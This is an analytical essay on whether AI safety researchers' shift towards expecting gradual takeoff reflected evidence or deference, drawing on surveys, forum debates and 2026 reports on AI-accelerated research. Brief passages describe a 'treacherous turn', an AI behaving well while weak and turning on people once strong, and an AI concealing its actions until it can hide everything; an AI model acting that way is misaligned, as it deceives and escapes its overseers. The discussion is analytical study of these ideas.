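If a funder influences its grantees, their views should shift after the funder's view does, and by more than the views of similar people it doesn't fund. Suppose 30% of each group expects a rapid takeoff. The funder then announces that it expects one too, and a year later the figure is 50% among grantees and 35% among the others. New evidence could explain the five-point rise that both groups share. The extra 15 points among grantees would suggest influence, unless the grantees had seen different evidence.

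A funder's announcement has to come before the change in grantees' views, and funders also learn from researchers. Berger wrote in a March 2026 letter that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. He cited measurements by METR and the research group Epoch AI, so researchers had influenced the funder. He also acknowledged that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far can drive bubbles. If grantees' views moved after his letter, an observer would have to check that they hadn't already been moving in response to the same measurements. Grantees may also have known his opinion before he published it.

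The field's size limits what such a comparison could detect. With 100 independent people in each group and about half of each holding the view, the gap between the groups would have to exceed about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance. But grants usually go to organisations. If each group consists of ten organisations with ten people each, and colleagues' views correlate at 0.3, each group provides only as much information as about 27 independent people. The gap would then have to exceed about 27 points, so even the large effect in the example could go undetected.

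Comparable people without funding are also hard to find in a field with so few funders. Unsuccessful applicants to training programmes might provide a comparison group. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which received $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, now admits between 4% and 7% of applicants, in cohorts of around 100. It could ask all applicants for their views on takeoff when they apply and again a year later, then compare those it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. Choosing at random among borderline applicants would be better still, because it would control for homophily and provide the experiment Manski wanted. That experiment would measure the effect of the whole programme, including mentors and new colleagues, rather than of money alone.

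None of these comparisons would detect the process that Holman and Bruner describe, in which grantees never change their minds. To detect it, an observer would have to check whether applicants who already shared the funder's view of takeoff won grants more often than equally capable applicants who did not. Funders hold the records of rejected applications, so they would have to take part in the study or release the data.

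## Surveys of takeoff views and of whom people defer to

Comparing grantees with other people, or early converts with late ones, requires knowing what individuals believed and when. Several surveys since 2016 provide some of this information. Some include questions about takeoff, and others show whose opinions people rely on.

### The retreat from one scenario

The clearest sign that AI safety researchers changed their own minds comes from a survey in August 2020. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, at organisations including MIRI, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an *existential catastrophe*, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been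 the cause, with a sixth option for anything else.

In the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after Bostrom's book, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they now thought this scenario less likely than they did in their first year in the field.

An influx of newcomers can't explain this result, because each respondent compared their own opinions at two different times. But the comparison relies on memory and doesn't show when or why people changed their minds.

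Clarke and colleagues warned that the 69% may reflect a growing belief that some other catastrophe would happen first, rather than doubts about fast takeoff. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Suppose that in 2014 a researcher put the chance of a "Superintelligence" catastrophe at 5% and the chance of all other AI catastrophes at 5% too, so that the scenario made up half of the total risk. By 2020 she has read about several other ways AI could go wrong, and raises their combined chance to 20%. The scenario's share falls to a fifth, although she finds fast takeoff just as plausible as before.

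The scenario also combines several claims, so a respondent could have turned against it because they doubted that one system would pull ahead, or that its goals would be hostile. Clarke and colleagues later thought it was probably a mistake to name the scenario after the book, which describes many.

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean. People are most likely to join a field when its central worry seems most convincing to them. If their opinions fluctuate at all, many will later hold a milder view than when they joined, even without seeing new evidence or copying anyone.

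Respondents did not agree on a replacement for the old scenario, which suggests that they had not moved to a new consensus. The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but individual estimates varied widely. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Estimates for "Superintelligence" were on average 13 percentage points from the mean, compared with about 28 if respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option.

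Respondents weren't confident in their answers either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds on a fair die).

Low confidence is evidence against the kind of fashion in which people count each repetition of an opinion as new evidence. It is not evidence against an information cascade, because people who follow one ought to be unsure. The spread of answers is more informative, because people who had all followed the same leader would probably have given similar numbers. No single replacement for the old scenario was fashionable, although rejecting that scenario may have been.

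Clarke told a reader that some of the scenarios were only weakly correlated. If respondents had belonged to rival schools, the correlations should have been stronger. However, respondents were told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which may have hidden some of the pattern. Clarke and colleagues published only an abbreviated version of the results, with no breakdown by employer or year of entry. A breakdown could have shown whether MIRI staff had changed their views as much as others, and whether people who joined in different years held different views.

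### Machine learning researchers as a comparison

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts put questions about takeoff to a different group, researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the last two surveys, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents, and compares them with the first. It defines *high-level machine intelligence* as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the takeoff questions are about what would happen after that.

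| Question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress over ten times faster in under five years? | About even | About even |
| Will technological progress speed up dramatically within 2 years? Within 30? | 20%; 80% | 20%; 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years? Within 30? | 10%; 50% | 10%; 60% |

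The typical respondent thus took an intelligence explosion seriously without expecting one, and this hardly changed in seven years. In the same surveys, forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive changed a lot. In 2016 respondents collectively gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later.

Machine learning researchers' views on takeoff therefore barely changed while views in AI safety were shifting. Both groups could see the same published advances in AI, so those advances alone probably weren't enough to change safety researchers' views. Something that reached safety researchers and few others probably contributed, such as Christiano's essay, AI Impacts' work on discontinuities or the opinions of people they respected. The comparison can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the people who made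 them.

The difference may have other causes. In 2016, machine learning researchers already doubted a sudden jump, so gradualist arguments had fewer views to change. Few of them had studied the question, and only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. The "about even" answer also covers 41% to 60%, so it could hide a modest shift.

Question wording strongly affected the answers. In 2023, some respondents estimated the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others estimated its probability by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. A question about automating all occupations produced a date of 2116, nearly 70 years later than the question about all tasks, although the two events are almost the same. AI Impacts keeps its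 questions almost identical from one survey to the next so that it can measure change, according to its *FAQ*. The AI safety surveys have no takeoff question in common, so an observer can't use them to measure change in this way.

In 2023, survey respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents, although both groups published at the same conferences. Training, culture or the views of people around them may have shaped their forecasts, as well as published evidence. How long respondents had worked in the field made no significant difference to their forecasts, contrary to what Planck's principle would suggest, but that comparison included only about 200 people.

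In another question, 671 people estimated how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". This is close to the question Manski wanted researchers to ask. Forecasts ranged so widely that some of the 44% had probably misjudged the typical view. Nobody seems to have asked AI safety researchers the same question about takeoff.

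### Interviews and a survey of leaders

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety experts to answer interview questions from their own model of the world, without deferring to others. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean reports more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, and thinks outsiders may underestimate how divided the field is.

Four of the 17 interviewees thought a "hard takeoff" likely, to varying degrees, and one thought it unlikely. The other twelve don't count as doubters, because not every topic came up in every interview. If opinion in the field were evenly split, a sample of five would include at least four who thought a hard takeoff likely about 19% of the time, so these numbers are weak evidence about the balance of opinion. However, none of the support came from MIRI, the organisation most associated with a hard takeoff,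 because nobody there was available for an interview.

These answers also don't directly contradict the earlier move towards gradualism. McLean defined "hard takeoff" by calendar time, as a transition that takes months, days or hours once AI can do AI research. Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. David Krueger thought it quite plausible that less than a month would separate a world in which the status quo still held from one in which superhuman AI was out of control. Cotra's and Krueger's forecasts are both compatible with smooth progress.

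Four interviewees complained that many people in the movement don't think enough for themselves and adopt the views of a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring". Daniel Filan said that many people's expectations had followed the latest success. They had once thought the first general AI would resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and now expected it to resemble a language model. Each breakthrough was real evidence, so this shift looks more like overreaction to news than copying, although the two could easily occur together.

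In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields were surveyed about when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2033. They weren't asked how quickly AI would improve after that.

The survey started an argument about how such agreement arises. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, recommended memos by leading advocates of those ideas, and then presented the poll as what leaders in the field think. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but didn't have full data. A record of which memos each attendee had read before answering would have made it easy to test whether the memos influenced the answers.

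Selection can also produce agreement before people in a field influence one another. A commenter on one of Clarke's later posts pointed out that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to a large survey of philosophers. Students who already believe in God are more likely to choose that speciality. Likewise, people who expect dangerous AI soon are more likely to end up leading organisations that try to prevent it.

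### Whom people say they follow

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) measured deference more directly. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines (how soon advanced AI will arrive). They could include themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

The most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Christiano, Yudkowsky, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. The overall pattern was the same when Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

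Clarke also grouped these people, because some of their views rest on similar assumptions. The Open Philanthropy cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, along with Cotra's report on timelines. Another cluster contained Yudkowsky and MIRI, and a third contained only Kokotajlo. So most respondents who deferred to a prominent person were drawing on one of about three bodies of thought. The largest funder's staff were also prominent among the field's most trusted forecasters, which would make it hard to separate the influence of money from the influence of ideas.

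The survey probably understates deference. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to the popular ones. More respondents also answered "myself" than Clarke had expected, perhaps because it's "cool to say you have inside views" (independent impressions). A reader suggested that the survey shows whom people *claim* to defer to. One forum user later admitted to having probably answered "inside view" when the truth was closer to confusion and beliefs picked up from people around them.

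The sample was small and self-selected. Respondents ranked their sources but didn't report how much weight they gave each one. They also decided for themselves what counted as deferring rather than thinking for oneself, so someone who had spent an hour checking one assumption in Cotra's report might reasonably have given either answer.

The survey was also about timelines, so its exact ranking may not apply to takeoff. A person may trust Cotra about when AI will arrive but Yudkowsky about what happens next. People probably also defer to a few people on takeoff, because it is at least as hard to judge for oneself as timelines are, and several of the same people write about both.

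Clarke's rankings imply that Cotra alone received more mentions than Yudkowsky and MIRI combined. If readers ranked people similarly on takeoff, they trusted Christiano's circle more than Yudkowsky's. A cascade towards gradualism would have needed this imbalance in trust. But the survey took place after the shift, so readers may have come to trust Christiano's circle because they had found its arguments better.

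The respondents also relied less than Clarke expected on AI Impacts' surveys of machine learning researchers and on the forecasting site Metaculus. Clarke approved of this, partly because AI experts aren't necessarily good forecasters. Even if there are good reasons to discount such sources, a community that does so loses a check on mistakes its members share.

### One opinion heard many times

Clarke explained the worry behind the survey in an earlier post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as independent impressions when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

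Suppose, with invented numbers, that hearing a respected researcher's opinion should double a listener's odds on a fast takeoff. A listener who starts at even odds should then reach 2:1, or 67%. If the listener instead hears the opinion from five friends who are repeating the researcher, and treats each friend as a separate source, the odds double five times and reach 32:1, or 97%. The listener should still be at 67%, because the five friends are passing on one opinion.

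Clarke feared that people would become too confident and, unlike followers in a cascade, too reluctant to change their minds. The 75 researchers in the 2020 survey had low confidence, so they don't seem to have made this mistake about risk scenarios. Forum users may still have made it about timelines.

Asking for reasons doesn't fully solve the problem. Emrik, a commenter on the post, warned that a listener who hears a forecast together with a technical argument may think the argument persuaded them when the speaker's reputation did. The speaker may also have left out objections to the argument. People who changed their views and cite a technical reason may therefore be deferring without knowing it, which is another reason to treat such citations as weak evidence.

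Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. He questioned a couple of those people, who had heard it from others and ultimately from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Gaensbauer no longer remembered what the milestone was, but AI reached it about a year later, so a belief that had spread almost entirely by deference turned out to be true.

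An informal poll by Kokotajlo came closer to measuring deference. He asked readers for their inside views on AI timelines and for their *all-things-considered* views, which also take other people's opinions into account. The timelines in their inside views were notably shorter. He inferred that deference was making the community's timelines longer, and thought the stigma attached to very short timelines might reinforce the effect. In the same discussion, a critic worried about a cascade towards short timelines, so each suspected that copying had helped the view he disagreed with.

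The poll is weak evidence, as Kokotajlo said. Respondents had read a post in which he discussed how much computing power advanced AI would need, and his arguments may have influenced their inside views. A gap between the two answers does show that people can report the two views separately and that the difference can be noticeable. It doesn't imply error, since deference can be rational.

### The dispute over deferring to Yudkowsky

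In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's estimates. He worried that newcomers in particular were following Yudkowsky, either directly or through "deference cascades", in which they follow people who follow him. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die because of AI. Garfinkel later noted that the piece had caused a strong reaction even though it offered no significant new arguments.

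This reaction suggests deference, but nobody had measured readers' probabilities before and after, so it may have reflected alarm more than changed beliefs.

Garfinkel listed predictions by Yudkowsky that had failed or now looked overconfident, and said he had picked them for that reason. At about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate he expected a small group with little computing power to make the decisive breakthrough, but progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

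Garfinkel also used the shift towards gradualism as evidence. He wrote that most researchers now gave less weight to Yudkowsky's main scenario than when they entered the field, which closely matches the 69% in Clarke and colleagues' survey. He also wrote that many no longer found the arguments for a sudden takeoff compelling. He later explained that the early case for fast takeoff had left some counterarguments unanswered, and that how many people they persuaded once published showed how serious the gap had been. He added that he wasn't claiming a consensus against fast takeoff.

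This reasoning works only if the counterarguments persuaded people. If people changed their minds because Christiano or their colleagues had, the size of the shift adds little to the case against Yudkowsky.

Richard Ngo disagreed with Garfinkel's essay. He argued that effective altruists had ended up "strongly moving in Yudkowsky's direction over the last decade", and considered this better evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement than Garfinkel's examples. The two claims are compatible, because Ngo was referring to Yudkowsky's broad concern about AI, which a community can come to share while giving up his picture of takeoff. But both men treated a change in the community's opinion as a sign of who had been right, and neither had data on how independently its members had changed their minds.

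Ngo also argued that people who state their own impressions in public will sometimes be badly wrong, while those who first adjust towards everyone else will look more reliable. If readers then defer to the second group, they are deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others, and the original thinkers lose influence. This affects any attempt to measure deference, because an observer can't judge either group fairly without knowing whether each person gave their own impression or an adjusted view.

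### The panel nobody has run

Each of these surveys has part of what an observer needs.

| Source | Takeoff | Change over time | Independent impressions | Sources of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Mixed with other claims | From memory | No | No |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016–2023 | Yes | Same questions, new samples | No | No |
| Clarke, October 2022 | No | No | Only as a possible answer | Yes |
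| Kokotajlo's poll | No | No | Yes, alongside overall views | No |
| McLean, 2023–2024 | In some interviews | No | Yes | No |
| Leaders' survey, February 2026 | No | No | No | No |

The field lacks a *panel*, a survey that questions the same people at regular intervals. Its members would give separate probabilities for a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, for different lengths of the transition, and for one project gaining a decisive lead. For each question, they would report their independent impression, their overall view, who had most influenced them, and their main reasons. They would also estimate what their colleagues think.

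Suppose two fields each lower their overall probability of a fast takeoff from 60% to 30%. The figures are invented averages.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A, independent impression | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Field A, overall view | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Field B, independent impression | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| Field B, overall view | 60% | 45% | 30% |

An ordinary survey would record the same change in both fields. In field A, people's own reasoning changed first and their overall views followed. In field B, people still found fast takeoff about as convincing as before, but they increasingly deferred to others instead of relying on that judgement. Field B looks much more like a fashion, unless its members had good reason to think that others knew more.

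The answers would also provide a rough measure of how much each person defers. If *w* is the weight a person gives to colleagues, then

overall view = (1 − *w*) × independent impression + *w* × colleagues' perceived view.

Someone whose own impression is 60%, who thinks colleagues average 20%, and whose overall view is 30% gives colleagues' views a weight *w* of 0.75. Asking people directly for their independent impressions partly avoids Manski's reflection problem.

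A panel also measures change more precisely than separate samples do. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between the averages of two samples of 200 people has a standard error of 3 points. If the same 200 people answer twice and their changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is about 1 point. Both standard errors would be higher if colleagues' forecasts tend to move together. Some people will also drop out of the panel. If those who leave the field are those who stopped believing its main view, the remaining members will seem more united than the original group was.

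The independent impression is the weak point, since people may not know where their opinions came from. Aaron Mai, a reader of Clarke's post, suggested an experiment that doesn't depend on their knowing. Participants state a probability, see another person's probability and answer again. The organisers compare the change with the update implied by Bayes' rule. For example, a participant with odds of 1:2 who sees odds of 3:1 should move to 3:2, or 60%, if the other person started from even odds and has independent evidence.

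A panel could extend this design by randomly assigning half the participants to see a forecast with a famous researcher's name on it and the other half to see the same forecast from an unnamed researcher. Any extra movement in the first group would come from the name, as when the British Association reversed its decision on Rayleigh's paper. A third group could see the researcher's argument without the name or the forecast, which would show how far the reasoning persuades people on its own.

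Participants would need a permanent code in place of their names, so that the organisers could link each person's answers across rounds without revealing them to an employer or funder. New members should join at every round and answer before they have spent much time in the field, because first impressions are the hardest to recover later. A new panel cannot recover what researchers thought between 2014 and 2021, so for those years an observer has to rely on what people wrote at the time, including statements that they had changed their minds.

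## The dated record of arguments and changes of mind

Researchers who describe their past beliefs in a survey may misremember them. The essays, forum posts and forecasts they published at the time don't have this problem, and they show who changed their mind, when, and what reason they gave. An observer can then check whether the reason was new and whether the person answered the best case for their old view.

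Suppose a researcher announces in May 2018 that she now expects a slow takeoff. If she cites an argument that appeared in February, quotes the strongest objection to it and explains why the objection fails, the argument probably contributed to her change of mind. If she cites only the growth records that Hanson was already using in 2008, and she has known about them for years, they can't explain why she changed her mind when she did. She may have been influenced by colleagues who were changing their views.

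Most people who change their minds never publish anything about it, so the written record probably overrepresents those who can put their reasons on paper. Publication dates can also mislead, because drafts circulate privately and an argument may have persuaded people months before it was published. One reader of a 2019 essay on AI risk guessed that it had been "one of those Google docs" that people discuss among themselves, and felt discouraged from commenting in public.

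### Newcomers, converts or a change of emphasis

In early 2019 Richard Ngo, who then described himself as a newcomer, listed several ways AI safety seemed to have changed over the previous decade. Researchers talked less about an AI improving itself and more about what happens as hardware scales up. He also thought a larger share of them now expected a slow takeoff.

Ngo offered three possible explanations, and would have been surprised if any one of them was mainly responsible for all the changes. People might have joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or readers might have misunderstood the proponents, who might also have stressed some of their beliefs more than others, so that only the emphasis had changed.

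Wei Dai, one of the field's early advocates, disputed Ngo's claim that disagreement among newcomers or conversions among veterans would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai objected that even an important field would have some of both, so they should count only if there were more than one would expect. Ngo replied that he had found more change than he had previously thought there was, which had lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Dai then realised that Ngo was comparing the amount of change with his own earlier estimate, while Dai was comparing it with what an important field would normally show.

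Dai's comparison is more useful for telling evidence from fashion because it is a likelihood ratio. Newcomers disagree and veterans convert in both evidence-driven and fashion-driven fields, so finding some of each reveals little. Another participant thought that most of the change was in emphasis. As narrow AI systems succeeded, it became easier to imagine people building a dangerous system one component at a time, and nobody needed self-improvement to explain how it could arise. If so, a real development in AI changed what researchers talked about without changing their beliefs very much.

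Arithmetic can narrow down how a field's views shifted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field grows from 50 people to 200 while the share who expect a slow takeoff rises from 20% to 70%. The number of gradualists then rises from 10 to 140. If no veteran leaves or changes their mind, 130 of the 150 newcomers must be gradualists.

| Veterans who convert to gradualism | Gradualists needed among 150 newcomers | Share of newcomers |
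|---|---|---|
| None of 40 | 130 | 87% |
| 20 of 40 | 110 | 73% |
| All 40 | 90 | 60% |

Even if every veteran converts, most newcomers must hold the new view. In a field growing this fast, the percentages depend mainly on what newcomers believe. Veterans are fewer but more informative, because they had already accepted the case for a sudden takeoff, so something had to change their minds. Some did change their minds, judging by the 69% in the 2020 survey who had come to think Bostrom's scenario less likely.

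### The arguments of February 2018

Christiano's essay gave a reason that was at least partly new. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He also replied to Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution. He said evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could jump suddenly as a side effect. Engineers, he argued, will be trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly.

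AI Impacts went through the arguments for a discontinuity one at a time. Yudkowsky, an opponent, first responded in a quick comment that many steps needed more detail but that the work had already raised the level of the debate. His praise is better evidence that the work was a serious argument than a supporter's would be.

All of this favours evidence over fashion. The reply about evolution addressed the main argument on the other side, and it was not available in 2014. But no new fact about AI had prompted either publication. Human evolution and the history of economic growth were old material, and Hanson had defended a gradual view for ten years without winning over the field. Christiano was a respected insider, and his reputation may have made that view acceptable to people who had ignored it when it came from Hanson, an economist outside the field. To separate the effect of Christiano's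 arguments from that of his reputation, an observer would need converts to explain which step of his reasoning had changed their minds.

### Risk arguments without the jump

While at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Tom Adamczewski examined how the wider case for worrying about AI had changed. In his reading, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combined the problem of giving an AI the right goals with the assumption of a discontinuous jump, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

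The jump supported that conclusion by explaining how one system could get far enough ahead of all others to dominate them, and why engineers could not solve the problem by trial and error. It also made a "treacherous turn" plausible, in which an AI behaves well while weak and turns on people once strong. If abilities rise gradually, weaker systems should try to deceive people and fail, which would give a warning.

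Christiano and Grace still worried about AI systems' goals, but their arguments no longer relied on a sudden jump in capabilities. They argued that if companies deploy AI widely before solving the problem of its goals, human values will slowly lose their influence over the future. Other writers pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones, and that it often wasn't clear which argument motivated a given person.

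This finding counts against the view that the field simply followed the evidence. If the conclusion had rested on the jump, people who stopped expecting a jump should have become less worried, at least until they had an equally careful argument to replace it. A community that keeps its conclusion while changing its premises may be attached to the conclusion for other reasons. In that case, takeoff views could have changed easily, since nobody's work or funding depended on them any longer.

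Readers of the summary suggested less damaging explanations. One suspected that many people who had worried about a jump always thought it less than 50% likely, perhaps very unlikely, but still worth preparing for. They could then emphasise other dangers without changing their probabilities. Another reader thought that by 2019 the field had come to count as members people who were already worried about the misuse of AI in 2010. Both suggestions are easy to test if people state probabilities, but few did at the time.

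### Fourteen months without a rebuttal

In April 2019 a LessWrong user posted the question *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019), which described the two publications as forceful and well received. Fourteen months after they appeared, the user had seen no rebuttal that was convincing, longer than a comment or by an established researcher. The user wrote that the longer this went on, the less weight they gave to the possibility that proponents of fast takeoff were right.

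Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that his colleagues had not had time to explain their views on takeoff, which had many parts, and that MIRI was trying to keep its researchers' time free for other work. He didn't want anyone to read the delay as agreement with Christiano.

Whether silence is evidence depends on how likely it would be if a good reply existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MIRI had a 40% chance of publishing a good reply within 14 months if it had one, and a 5% chance of publishing something convincing if it didn't. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, in favour of there being no good reply, which moves even odds to a probability of 61%. If the same chances applied to every further 14 months, silence until September 2021 would have raised the ratio to about 4 and the probability to 80%. So the author was right to make some adjustment, and Bensinger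 was right that it should be small at first. But a community that treats silence as defeat risks drifting towards whichever side has more time to write.

In the thread, unlike in the surveys, people also separate their own reasoning from their deference to others. One participant basically accepted the arguments for a gradual takeoff but had not fully adopted the conclusion, because many others still believed in a fast one. Most of this person's research already assumed a gradual takeoff. The person who asked the question seems to have been in the same position, persuaded by the arguments but hesitant out of respect for those who disagreed. In both cases, independent impressions changed before overall views did, the reverse of what happens when people adopt a view because it is popular. These are only two people, but they are among the clearest cases in the written record.

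Not everyone in the thread was persuaded. One participant complained that the AI Impacts page read as though its author had written the conclusion first. Lukas Gloor sketched reasons to expect a rapid takeoff even without a discontinuity. If progress is smooth but steep enough, and companies release a new system only every couple of months, the gap between successive systems could be enormous. He asked readers who found his sketch unconvincing not to move further against fast takeoff, because he had never checked whether its main proponents would argue the same way. Bensinger passed on a similar point from MIRI's Nate Soares, who thought "discontinuity" misdescribed his position. Soares expected the decisive gains to come from new systems on much steeper curves than their predecessors.

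### The reply of 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky replied at length to Christiano's essay, section by section, and the two then debated it. In the transcript, they disagree most sharply about whether an AI that is nearly as good as another will have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky thought this did not follow. He said AlphaGo added only a few ideas to earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in Go. He also argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything, so a small gain in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour.

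Yudkowsky also returned to human evolution, arguing that a modest number of new genes had unlocked the ability to master many new fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He thought Christiano expected smooth AI progress by default and had offered no model of how it would differ from human evolution. Yudkowsky himself mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until the world ended abruptly.

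Yudkowsky used new examples to defend a position he had held since 2008, so Kuhn would have recognised the field's most prominent veteran as a holdout. The debate matters more for how it affected other people's reasons. Anyone who had discounted fast takeoff because no rebuttal existed lost that reason when the transcript appeared, and should have given fast takeoff somewhat more credence again unless they found the reply weak. People who had relied on Christiano's reasoning would have needed to say where Yudkowsky went wrong, while those who had followed the crowd could ignore the exchange. An observer could count how many gradualists responded in each of these ways in their writing from 2022 onwards.

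### The September warning

For most of this history, both sides argued from analogies, but by the summer of 2026 they had measurements of AI systems doing AI research. In August, according to GovAI's summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed tasks that would take its staff days.

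The September warning that Hinton signed is Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Its 22 authors also include Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Dong (2026), writing for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes the paper's central calculation, which depends on how much progress each increase in research effort yields. If this value is above 1, automated researchers produce better automated researchers fast enough for progress to accelerate. Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9. If such returns continued after full automation, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

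The reason here was clearly new, since nobody could have cited those figures in 2025. According to Olson, the paper also discussed obstacles that might prevent an explosion, including limits on computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and the time it takes to train a model. Hinton's account of the timing fits too. On 3 October he wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

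The case for fashion is weaker, but it has some support. The most striking numbers came from companies that employ some of the authors, and outsiders could not check them. A joint paper also records only what all its authors could sign, which may hide large differences between them. Nor does signing it show that someone changed their mind. Davidson, one of the 22, had been forecasting a rapid transition for years. Sören Mindermann, another author, appears to be the user who asked for rebuttals in 2019. If so, someone who was then losing confidence in a fast takeoff helped write the most prominent warning of an intelligence explosion seven years later. Those positions don't necessarily conflict, because the 2019 question was mostly about discontinuity.

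### METR's report and the November revisions

On 5 November the research organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to company data and about 15 interviews with employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

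Revisions followed within days. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she worked out what a doubling implies. Training compute was growing at roughly its old rate, so algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast. Research depends on experiments, which need computing power, as well as on labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Because easy ideas run out sooner when progress is fast, she raised her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve.

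The AI Futures Project followed on 10 November. This forecasting group, which includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development that year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The group had last published forecasts in August, when even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of the forecasters now expected an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. They named METR's report as the largest influence on the change.

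This is about as close as the takeoff debate has come to a proper test. The group had publicly stated its probabilities less than three months earlier, and the result fell far outside what its model predicted. If a faster model had given the result a 40% chance, the report should have raised the odds on that model more than tenfold.

The group's earlier record helps its case, because it had moved in both directions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and listed the new models and measurements responsible. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only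 slightly shorter forecasts. A year earlier, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps he had thought possible. Forecasters following a fashion for rapid takeoff would have had little reason to publish results like these.

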